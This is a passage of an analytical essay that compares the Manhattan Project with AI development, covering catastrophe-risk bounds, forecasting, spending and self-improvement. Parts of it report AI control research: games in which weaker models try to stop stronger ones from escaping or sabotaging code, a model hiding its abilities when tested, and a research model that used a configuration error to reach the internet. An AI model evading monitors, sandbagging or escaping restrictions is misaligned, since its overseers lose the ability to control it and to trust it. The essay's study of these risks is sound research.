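The designers of Castle Bravo made a serious mistake even though they had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion. Ord thinks this should reduce our confidence in the earlier work on the atmosphere. He argues that before risking everyone's life, scientists should show that the chance of a major error in their calculation is below 1%. The scientists in 1942 also worked in secret, without outside review, on a weapon their country badly wanted. He suggests that the project could have appointed one group to argue against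 going ahead and another to study the problem independently.

For example, suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at three in a million but has a 1% chance of containing a major error, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then about 0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.001, or 13 in a million. Most of it comes from the chance of an error, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

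But the Castle Bravo designers were estimating the most likely yield, and neglecting one reaction was enough to make their estimate badly wrong. The scientists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere wanted an upper limit, so they assumed far more fusion than they expected. Many ordinary mistakes would have left their conclusion intact. An upper limit can still fail if it omits an important process, as the Castle Bravo estimate did, but it is much harder to overturn than a best estimate.

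### Why AI has no such calculation

Researchers cannot set a similar limit on AI because they have neither a quantity that must cross a known threshold before a model becomes dangerous nor a way to calculate that quantity's greatest possible value. Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI laboratory when it began in 2013, blames the word "intelligence". In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an article for the investment firm Pebblebed, he writes that there is no solid concept of intelligence from which anyone could prove theorems or "compute bounds on its capabilities". He thinks people should instead reason about AI from computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work different problems require.

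No known theorem prevents an AI system from becoming better than people at tasks people already do, and it would not have to do more than that to be dangerous. Some mathematical limits would apply even to a superintelligent machine. For example, no computer program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But people cannot do this either, and they have still built nuclear weapons and run governments.

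Companies test their models instead. Häggström compares the closing caveat of the 1946 report with a passage in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The wording is similar, but the physicists' conclusion covered every temperature they could calculate, including ones no bomb could reach, while OpenAI's covered only the situations its testers had tried.

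Häggström himself explains that this is a serious weakness because testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, and users often discover new abilities months after its release. A sufficiently capable model might also realise that it was being tested and hide what it could do, a problem physicists do not face when they measure nitrogen nuclei.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included the physicist Max Tegmark, is the most direct attempt to fill this gap. It proposes that researchers estimate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. The group calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the story about Compton's figure, which they consider apocryphal. They give the figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number Kent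 reports.

They studied a plan in which a trusted but weaker AI model supervises a stronger one. If the stronger one proves safe, it supervises a still stronger one, and so on. To measure how well this might work, they had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. Villagers try to identify a killer among them, a judge decides which of two debaters is right, an auditor looks for sabotage hidden in code, and a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping from a fictional company.

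They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the guard's score is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. A chain of supervisors succeeds only if every guard in it wins, so its chance of success is the product of the separate chances. Replacing one gap of 400 points with two of 200 therefore lowers the chance of success from 9% to about 6%. A chain helps only if the game favours the guard. If the guard has a built-in advantage of 400 points, the chance of success is 50% with a single step, and splitting the gap into two steps raises it to about 58%.

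The group then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game. The results were 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for sabotaged code, 13.5% for the hidden killer and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

Engels and colleagues also consider repeated tests of such control. If each test carries a probability p of permanent failure, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after log(0.5)/log(1 − p) tests, or about 34 when p is 2%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept a 2% risk for AI development as a whole. Häggström similarly warns that if companies accepted that risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after "a few dozen releases".

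The formulas are sound, but their results are only as accurate as the value of p put into them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified, that they told the models to deceive instead of studying models that did so without being told, and that a model role-playing an escape may not be able to carry one out. In the escape game, more capable AI players were hardly any better at escaping. That would be very reassuring if it held outside the game, but it may only reflect how a third model judged the players' plans. The researchers therefore recommend more realistic experiments before anyone uses the method to estimate the real risk.

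A more basic objection is that this proposal conflicts with what Häggström and Adams say, though neither discusses it. Häggström writes that no reliable probability of catastrophe exists for the release of a new AI model, and Adams denies that anyone has a concept of intelligence precise enough to calculate with. The MIT group used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, as a stand-in for general intelligence, then fitted lines to the results and extended them to stronger models. The Compton constant would therefore come from another scaling law, with the same weakness as the others. It would be least reliable for a superintelligent system, which would be far beyond every model in the data and might behave in ways that no weaker model had.

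The method could still help compare ways of supervising AI, since a plan that fails against today's models is unlikely to work against much stronger ones. This is a more modest use than its name suggests. Engels and colleagues report that Hinton considers loss of control the likely outcome of superintelligence, that Amodei has put the risk at 10% to 20%, and that LeCun considers it negligible. In 1942 Teller gave up his fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere when his colleagues showed him the energy balance. Nobody has yet produced a comparable calculation for AI that would give Hinton or LeCun reason to change his mind.

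## Whether money can buy time in AI as it did for the bomb

Groves was willing to spend money to save time. Ord puts the cost of the US programme at $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about 0.75% of one year's GDP. Just over half of the spending came in 1944, so the project took about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. Ord also mentions "a two-thousandth of GDP", but that is 0.05%, which does not fit his own figures. The bomb was expensive for a single weapon, but it cost only as much as nine days of American war spending and less than a third of what the country spent on tanks.

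The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944. About half a million people worked on the project at some point, because working conditions were bad and many left. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part.

About two thirds of the money paid for building facilities and one third for running them. Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium plants, took 60% of the total, and the plutonium works at Hanford took 20%.

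### Insight and grind

Most of this spending bought what Ord calls grind, the steady work that money speeds up. Insight is much harder to buy. Ord doubts that any country could have gained many more elite scientists between 1939 and 1945, and other wartime projects such as radar needed them too. The United States had so many partly because of its good universities and partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe, neither of which Groves could have bought. The 8% of the budget that went to science therefore understates how much the bomb depended on it.

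The design of the first reactors shows how much a cheap idea could matter. A reactor needs a material such as graphite to slow its neutrons, and the obvious design, which mixes the uranium evenly with this material, needs enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction. In July 1939 Szilard thought of spacing lumps of uranium in a lattice inside the graphite, which works with natural uranium. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures until their spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Germans used layers for most of the war and first tried a lattice in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them.

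The Germans also measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work. They never discovered the mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. A bigger budget might have helped here by paying for a second team to repeat the measurement with purer graphite, though it could not have guaranteed that they would find the mistake.

### Surface area and the runway

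Levin and Maas argue that a field's readiness for a project like the bomb depends on its "surface area", meaning how far people can divide the problem into parts and work on them at the same time. They suggest that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

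Levin and Maas give no equation, but one that computer scientists use for dividing up calculations expresses the same idea:

T = S + W/n

In a simple model, the time to finish a project is T = S + W/n, where S is the time taken by steps that have to happen one after another, W is the time the divisible work would take at today's budget, and n is the new budget divided by today's. Suppose a project would take ten years at today's budget. If only two of those years are sequential, ten times the money cuts the total to 2.8 years. If eight are sequential, it cuts the total only to 8.2 years.

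A field reaches what Levin and Maas call the runway when S has become small enough for a huge project to finish within several years. They take the Manhattan Project's three and a half years as typical and Apollo's eight as the upper limit. They describe three possibilities for AGI:

- Researchers still need more basic theory before they reach a runway. Levin and Maas thought this most likely in 2020.
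- The field is already on the runway, perhaps because larger versions of existing systems would be enough.
- AGI has no runway, because a single discovery will suddenly make existing computers and software sufficient.

These possibilities lead to different forecasts. If AI is on the runway, a forecaster can start from the length of past crash programmes. If it is still approaching one, the forecaster has to add an unknown wait for theory. If there is no runway, extra money hardly changes the date and AGI could arrive with little warning. Levin and Maas consider this last case unlikely because the bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. But somebody had already decided that each of these projects required it, so they are weak evidence about problems that one clever idea could solve.

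### The six signs in late 2026

Levin and Maas list six signs that would suggest a field has reached its runway. The most important is a set of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. This sign is absent. OpenAI has announced dates for an AI research intern and an automated researcher but has not published the component tasks, and LeCun and Sutskever disagree about what is missing. It would be unfair to demand a complete list from AI developers, since Groves's was incomplete in 1942, but he could at least name the materials he needed and the kind of weapon he wanted to build.

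Another sign is a "production function", an estimate of how much progress a developer gets from more computing power, data or other resources. Scaling laws provide part of this by estimating how a model's error falls as those resources grow, but the rest is unclear. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that an attempt to measure how well computing power and researchers can replace each other was inconclusive. They also found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for their own research. A government that took over a laboratory might have better figures, but an outsider can't tell whether an extra billion dollars should go to chips or people.

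AI clearly meets the test of capital intensity, since its progress depends on things that money can buy in bulk. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing models. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But capital intensity is weaker evidence than it seems that money can buy time, because a field can need enormous amounts of equipment and still lack an idea it needs.

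It is harder to judge whether AI has enough parallel approaches. Several well-funded companies are trying to build AGI, and LeCun is pursuing a different kind of system. But most of the leading companies train large language models and then improve them with reinforcement learning. If that method has a basic flaw, they may all fail for the same reason. AI has enough parallel approaches to find ordinary improvements, but it is unclear whether it has enough to find a missing principle.

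Feedback is fast for tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code runs or a proof is valid, so models can practise on them millions of times. Developers wait much longer to learn whether a new design works at full size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. Much of the feedback Groves had was slower still, and he waited about two years to see a full-scale separation plant work properly. This sign is met for tasks that a computer can check and only partly met elsewhere.

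The last sign is the behaviour of companies and governments that may know more than the public. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that nobody could make a convincing case that AGI was close enough to reach with an all-out effort. By the same reasoning, today's spending suggests that somebody can. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But companies now earn money from AI well before reaching AGI, so they could rationally spend this much even if they thought AGI was far away. The evidence from governments is weaker. An American commission has called for a project to acquire AGI, but the Genesis Mission has other goals. Companies' spending meets this sign, but it is unclear whether that spending means they think AGI is close.

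### A sprint paid for by companies

Levin and Maas expected a sprint to cost about $80 billion a year, or 0.4% of American GDP in 2020. They thought this was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", which was a reasonable view in 2020. Apart from the space station, the most expensive scientific projects they compared it with cost less than $2 billion a year.

Six years later, four companies are spending about nine times that amount. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range. The table compares this spending with that on the bomb and with two estimates from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for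 Epoch AI. The last two shares use a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which Berg and Ho's figures imply.

| Spending | Amount in a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project in 1944 | About $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| The same share in 2020, from Levin and Maas | $80 billion | 0.4% |
| The same share in 2025, from Berg and Ho | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo's peak share in 2025, from Berg and Ho | $244 billion | 0.8% |
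| OpenAI's computing power in 2026 | About $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Capital spending by four technology companies in 2026 | $720 to $740 billion | 2.4% |

The last row exaggerates the effort to build AGI, and no AI developer is known to spend 0.4% of GDP on research towards it. The four companies' spending also covers warehouses, offices and equipment for ordinary cloud services, and some of it is outside the United States. They use much of their AI equipment to answer customers' questions rather than to train models. The totals also depend on what one counts. Fitzgerald puts spending in the first nine months of 2026 at more than $515 billion, while a Turkish financial site's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* gives $496.7 billion for data centres and other fixed assets. The four companies also compete with one another, whereas Groves controlled a single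 budget.

Levin and Maas were wrong about what companies could afford. One reason may be that an AI company that falls short of AGI can still sell what it has built, so it can keep raising money for the next attempt. A government's decision to fund a bomb is different, and Ord compares it to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize.

That money can also run out in a way that wartime funds did not. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent almost all their operating cash flow on fixed assets, and Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they brought in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four companies'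 combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion as investors reacted to the latest results. Groves had to satisfy a few officials and members of Congress, but AI companies have to satisfy shareholders and lenders every quarter. Any forecast that spending will keep growing therefore assumes that investors will keep funding it.

### What a national project could add

The money made a big difference to the bomb partly because the Americans had spent so little before. The hundredfold rise in spending under Groves started from only $15 million over three years. No government could match that rise for AI now. A hundred times the four companies' capital spending would be more than $70 trillion, over twice American GDP. Even a tenfold rise would take nearly a quarter of GDP, a share that countries usually spend only in a major war.

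A government could instead gather the existing equipment into one project. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power this would provide. They measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Berg and Ho calculated that a project with Apollo's share of GDP could buy chips for three years and then carry out a single 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. When they projected Nvidia's sales instead, they got about 27 million H100-equivalent chips and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

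One estimate is that a project spending the same share of GDP as Apollo could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used and about two years ahead of the trend. People sometimes call this the Manhattan Project scenario, but the Manhattan Project's share of GDP was smaller. With that share, the first method used for the estimate would give half of what it gives with Apollo's, or about 3,000 times GPT-4.

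The two-year gain would come largely from pooling companies' resources. Berg and Ho point out that their Apollo-sized budget roughly matches what American companies would spend on AI chips anyway. They estimate that pooling would multiply the largest project's computing power four or five times, which alone would bring it forward by about a year. The companies have since increased their spending, so pooling probably matters more now relative to new public money. In May 2026 the world had around 20 million H100 equivalents. If that stock keeps doubling every seven months, it will pass 100 million by the end of 2027, and Berg and Ho's project would need only about a fifth of it.

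Some delays would remain however much the government spent. Berg and Ho's project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could get it by claiming gas-fired power stations already planned for 2027 and using emergency powers to move its orders to the front of the queue. This would help one project by making other buyers wait, but it would not immediately produce more turbines. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to take four or five years and estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

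Developers also need to do smaller trial runs and wait for the results before they risk a large one. Berg and Ho think such steps may help explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Their two-year estimate is therefore for how much sooner the computing power would exist, and the gain in AI's abilities could be smaller. If AI lacks an important principle, the gain towards AGI might be smaller still, although the extra computers would let researchers test more ideas.

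### How developers divide their computing power

AI developers already use most of their research computing power to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and unreleased models. According to Epoch AI, the total was expected to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

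The $5 billion is itself uncertain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread some research costs over several years. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they sold shares to the public:

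| Company | Research computing budget | Share spent on final training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. The estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

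OpenAI's 90% and the Manhattan Project's 8% for science measure different things, so they don't show that AI is nearly all insight and the bomb was nearly all routine work. OpenAI rented its computers in 2024, so the cost of building data centres appears in other companies' accounts. If that cost were included, the total for AI would also show heavy spending on construction. Some of the 90% also went to routine production, such as generating training data.

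The share spent on experiments counts against the idea that developers already have a finished design and only need to build it at full size, because they would then have less reason to experiment so much. It also shows that Ord's distinction between insight and grind is less sharp in AI. A laboratory with enough chips can test hundreds of ideas at once, so money buys more chances of an insight than it did in 1939. Researchers still have to choose which ideas to test and recognise a surprising result.

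### AI that works on AI

AI models now do some of this research themselves. In a document published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic said its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company also says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

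Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, think the fourfold gain is probably too high. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and lines of code measure activity better than progress. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Laboratories also report that, on tests of AI research, models beat people at improving a program's performance but often fail at complex debugging.

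The important question for a forecaster is whether the help that AI gives could eventually keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues answer it with a product of three quantities:

F = r × e × c

Here r measures how strongly extra research effort improves AI algorithms, e measures how much effective research effort rises when models become more capable, and c measures how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If F is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, so progress speeds up by itself. If F is below 1, the effect fades unless laboratories keep adding staff and equipment.

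They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set r at 1. They estimate c at 6.5, which means making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to the index. F therefore passes 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%.

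Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the later fourfold gain is real, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which makes F about 0.56. METR's survey figures would give only 2% to 4% a point.

The conclusion that AI cannot yet sustain its own acceleration is less certain than these numbers make it seem. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Changing only that value would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They call their calculation very rough and expect the feedback to strengthen, because a point gained by today's models helps researchers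 more than a point gained by early ones.

Even weak feedback can bring a date forward. If all three quantities stayed constant, the long-run growth in efficiency produced by new staff and chips would be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − F). The same formula describes how neutrons multiply in a reactor that has not yet gone critical. With F at 0.56, growth would be about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold and warns that AI could cross it before anyone notices progress speeding up, and that progress could be very fast even below it.

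Any acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI learns to do one of them at almost no cost. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI can improve the other. Some gains are also limited. For example, a program that uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed by using them better. AI might improve fastest at research whose results a computer can check, while getting only slightly better at judging which problems matter.

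The Manhattan Project had no such feedback, so forecasters who use its three years as a guide may overestimate how long AI will take, even if they are right about where AI stands today.

### Wartime urgency and the pauses of 2026

Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for starting the American and British programmes, though Ord is surprised by how little either country spied on the German one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late in 1944 after he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed. The project kept up its pace even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

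Levin and Maas worry that governments could start a similar race over AGI. A government that believed it could sprint to AGI would assume that its rivals could too, and might start early in case they did. Companies already compete in this way, but in 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice. The first pause, in the summer, lasted two weeks. A few weeks later, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and in September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

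The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI used the time to have AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

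Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of one doubling. Even if OpenAI had lost all of that time, its automated researcher would be delayed only from March to April 2028. The pauses are more useful as evidence of what could happen after a worse incident. In September OpenAI also stopped using its most advanced models inside the company, so it lost the use of some of its AI research systems while trying to make them safe. The more a laboratory relies on AI for research, the more such a pause will slow it down.

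Groves also had powers that AI companies lack, such as forcing people to leave their homes to make room for the project's sites. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A government that treated AI as a wartime emergency could override some of this opposition, force companies to pool their chips and prevent them from pausing.

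But war could also delay AI. Berg and Ho consider a conflict over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The American government might then want AGI much more urgently while losing its main supply of these chips. Groves did not face this problem, because most of what he needed was in North America or already on its way there.

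## How much a forecaster should infer from one success

The Manhattan Project took three years, but nobody can tell from a single case whether three years is typical. A forecaster who wants to apply its speed to AI needs to know how similar efforts turned out, including the ones most people have forgotten.

### Reference class forecasting

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members' guesses of how much longer the work would take ranged from 18 months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox knew this but had still guessed as optimistically as everyone else. The team finished eight years later.

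In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a procedure for avoiding this mistake:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases.
2. Find out how their results varied.
3. Estimate the new case from its own details.
4. Judge how well estimates of this sort have predicted results before.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further if such estimates have predicted poorly.

If A is the class average and E is the forecaster's own estimate, the corrected estimate is A + r(E − A), where r runs from 0, when such estimates have been worthless, to 1, when they have been perfect. Suppose the finished textbooks took eight and a half years on average, the team expected two, and r is 0.2. The corrected estimate is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years. This applies only if the team finishes, so a forecaster also has to report the 40% chance that it won't.

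The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a tool for governments. In guidance for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004, he and his colleagues used past rail projects to calculate how much planners should add to a budget. Adding 40% would give them an even chance of staying within it, and adding 57% would give them an 80% chance. This was possible because there were dozens of finished railways to compare, all with recorded budgets and costs.

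People who use the Manhattan Project to predict AI usually have one case, and they know about it because it succeeded. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that the next attempt at something will succeed, after s successes in n attempts:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After one success in one attempt, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 2/3 chance of success, so even a forecaster who knew only of the American bomb should not be confident that the next crash programme will work. And 2/3 is too high, because the rule assumes that the forecaster would also have counted a failure. If the bomb had failed, hardly anyone would now suggest a Manhattan Project for AI. The bomb's success therefore shows that such projects can work, but it is almost no evidence of how often they do.

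### The five wartime programmes

Ord calls the wartime race for the bomb "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers attempted it.

| Country | Commitment during the war | Some of its main difficulties | First bomb of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor until September 1942, then major | Slow to organise work on a fast-neutron bomb | July 1945 |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940, then a partner of the Americans | Measured graphite wrongly | October 1952 |
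| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, low priority after the German invasion of 1941, moderate from 1943 | Little uranium, and no workable reactor layout until its spies reported in 1943 | August 1949 |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Measured graphite wrongly and ran short of heavy water | None |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Little uranium | None |

Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 29% chance of success after one success in five, but these five attempts were not independent. British scientists joined the American project, the Soviet Union spied on both countries, and the Allies sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water. The efforts also differed in size. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the Americans were hiring tens of thousands of people.

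According to the table, a country that started bomb research in 1939 or 1940 had a poor chance of having a bomb by 1945. The only country that made a major commitment got its bomb within three years, but that is again a single case. The postwar programmes would add more cases of major commitment. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after it greatly expanded its effort in August 1945, and Britain tested one less than six years after deciding to build it in January 1947. But both already knew that a bomb would work, which Ord counts among the most important secrets of the war. The first country to try had to commit its money without knowing this. AI developers are in a similar position to that first country, since the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible but not that anyone can build it with a particular method or budget.

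The five programmes are more useful as evidence about individual steps. Ord listed the prerequisites for the bomb and rated the difficulty of each, partly by how many countries failed at it or lost years on it. For example, all five powers began work on reactors before they knew that a reactor would also make material for a bomb, so the idea of building one was evidently easy to reach. But only the Americans had a reactor running when the war ended. Someone forecasting AI could ask which steps several laboratories have managed independently, which only one has managed, and which none has.

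### Crash programmes in immature fields

A forecaster who thinks AI still lacks important principles should look at large programmes in fields that also lacked them. Three of the best-known programmes began with goals nearly as ambitious as building the bomb.

| Programme | Goal | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war on cancer, from 1971 | Cure or control cancer, which some supporters hoped to do by 1976 | Over $100 billion in the first four decades | Cures for a few cancers. The overall death rate, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 and then fell by about a third in thirty years. |
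| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992 | Computers that could reason, translate and hold conversations | $400 million | Working parallel computers for logical inference, but no general reasoning and few buyers |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 to 1993 | Machine intelligence, shown in a self-driving military vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles | $1 billion | Better speech recognition and parallel computers, but no general machine intelligence |

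In January 1971 President Nixon compared the campaign against cancer with the atomic bomb project, calling for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and took man to the moon. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, replied that an all-out effort at that stage would be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Nobody yet knew which genes caused cancer or how. Much of the later fall in cancer deaths came from people giving up smoking, which had little to do with a crash programme in the laboratory.

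The Fifth Generation project had a ten-year plan. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the project alarmed the Americans into setting up their own research consortium. DARPA also had a schedule for its programme, with advances in chips, computer design and software due in time for the military demonstrations. Both organisations could list the tasks they had planned, but finishing those tasks would not have produced the intelligence they wanted.

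These failures are weaker evidence against a crash programme for AI than they seem, because the two computing projects were small. DARPA spent roughly $100 million a year, which as a share of American GDP was about a two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's spending in 1944. A much larger budget might have achieved more, but it could not have bought the computing power that today's AI needs. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, performed about two billion operations a second. Training GPT-4 at that speed would have taken more than 300 million years, or more than 300,000 years with a thousand Cray-2s.

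The class is also as biased towards failure as the bomb alone is towards success, because people remember the programmes in it as warnings. The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule, for less than $3 billion. A forecaster who decides which fields were immature after seeing the results will always find that programmes in immature fields fail. Leaving out the genome project because biologists already knew how to read DNA when they started risks this mistake. If Groves's plants had never produced enough uranium, historians might now list the Manhattan Project alongside the war on cancer as a project that started too soon.

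### Davidson's estimate

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to estimate when AGI will arrive from classes like these. Davidson, who worked for Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each year this person learns how much work has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about how the systems work or what they can do.

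Laplace's rule is a natural place to start, treating each year as an attempt. But before any attempts it gives a 50% chance of success, so the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop should have expected AGI within a year with even odds, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower chance for the first year, which he took from four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he found it |
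|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000. His conservative estimate is 1 in 300 and his optimistic one 1 in 50. | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
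| Notable unsolved problems in mathematics | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the class he trusted most, he listed 11 cases, with a median time to completion of 75 years. All 11 had succeeded, so he lowered the estimate to allow for fields that never reached their goals. As a check, he counted about ten technologies in 2020 that might transform society. He doubted that even one would arrive within a decade, so a method that gave each of them a high chance had to be wrong.

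He settled on 1 in 300, with a reasonable range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and thought anything above 1 in 50 would be hard to justify. When he counted calendar years from 1956, this gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in research work instead raised the chance to 8%, and counting growth in the computing power behind the largest AI system raised it to 15%. After averaging these and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His reasonable range was 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

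The most obvious objection is that a forecaster has no reason to ignore what AI can do. The person in isolation would not know that a machine can hold a conversation or write software. Davidson accepts this and presents his result as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. He also calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Someone impressed by recent models may well think they have such evidence, but they have to make that case from the models and not from the history of other technologies.

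Another objection is that the first year of AI research was not a real attempt at AGI, since nobody could have built it in 1957 and researchers probably had to solve many problems first. To test this, Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires 100 separate achievements but the chance of success over the first century stays the same. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because this version puts less probability on the early years and more on later ones. But he did not assume that any particular number of achievements remained. Someone who agrees with LeCun that several breakthroughs are still missing would have to lower the figure again.

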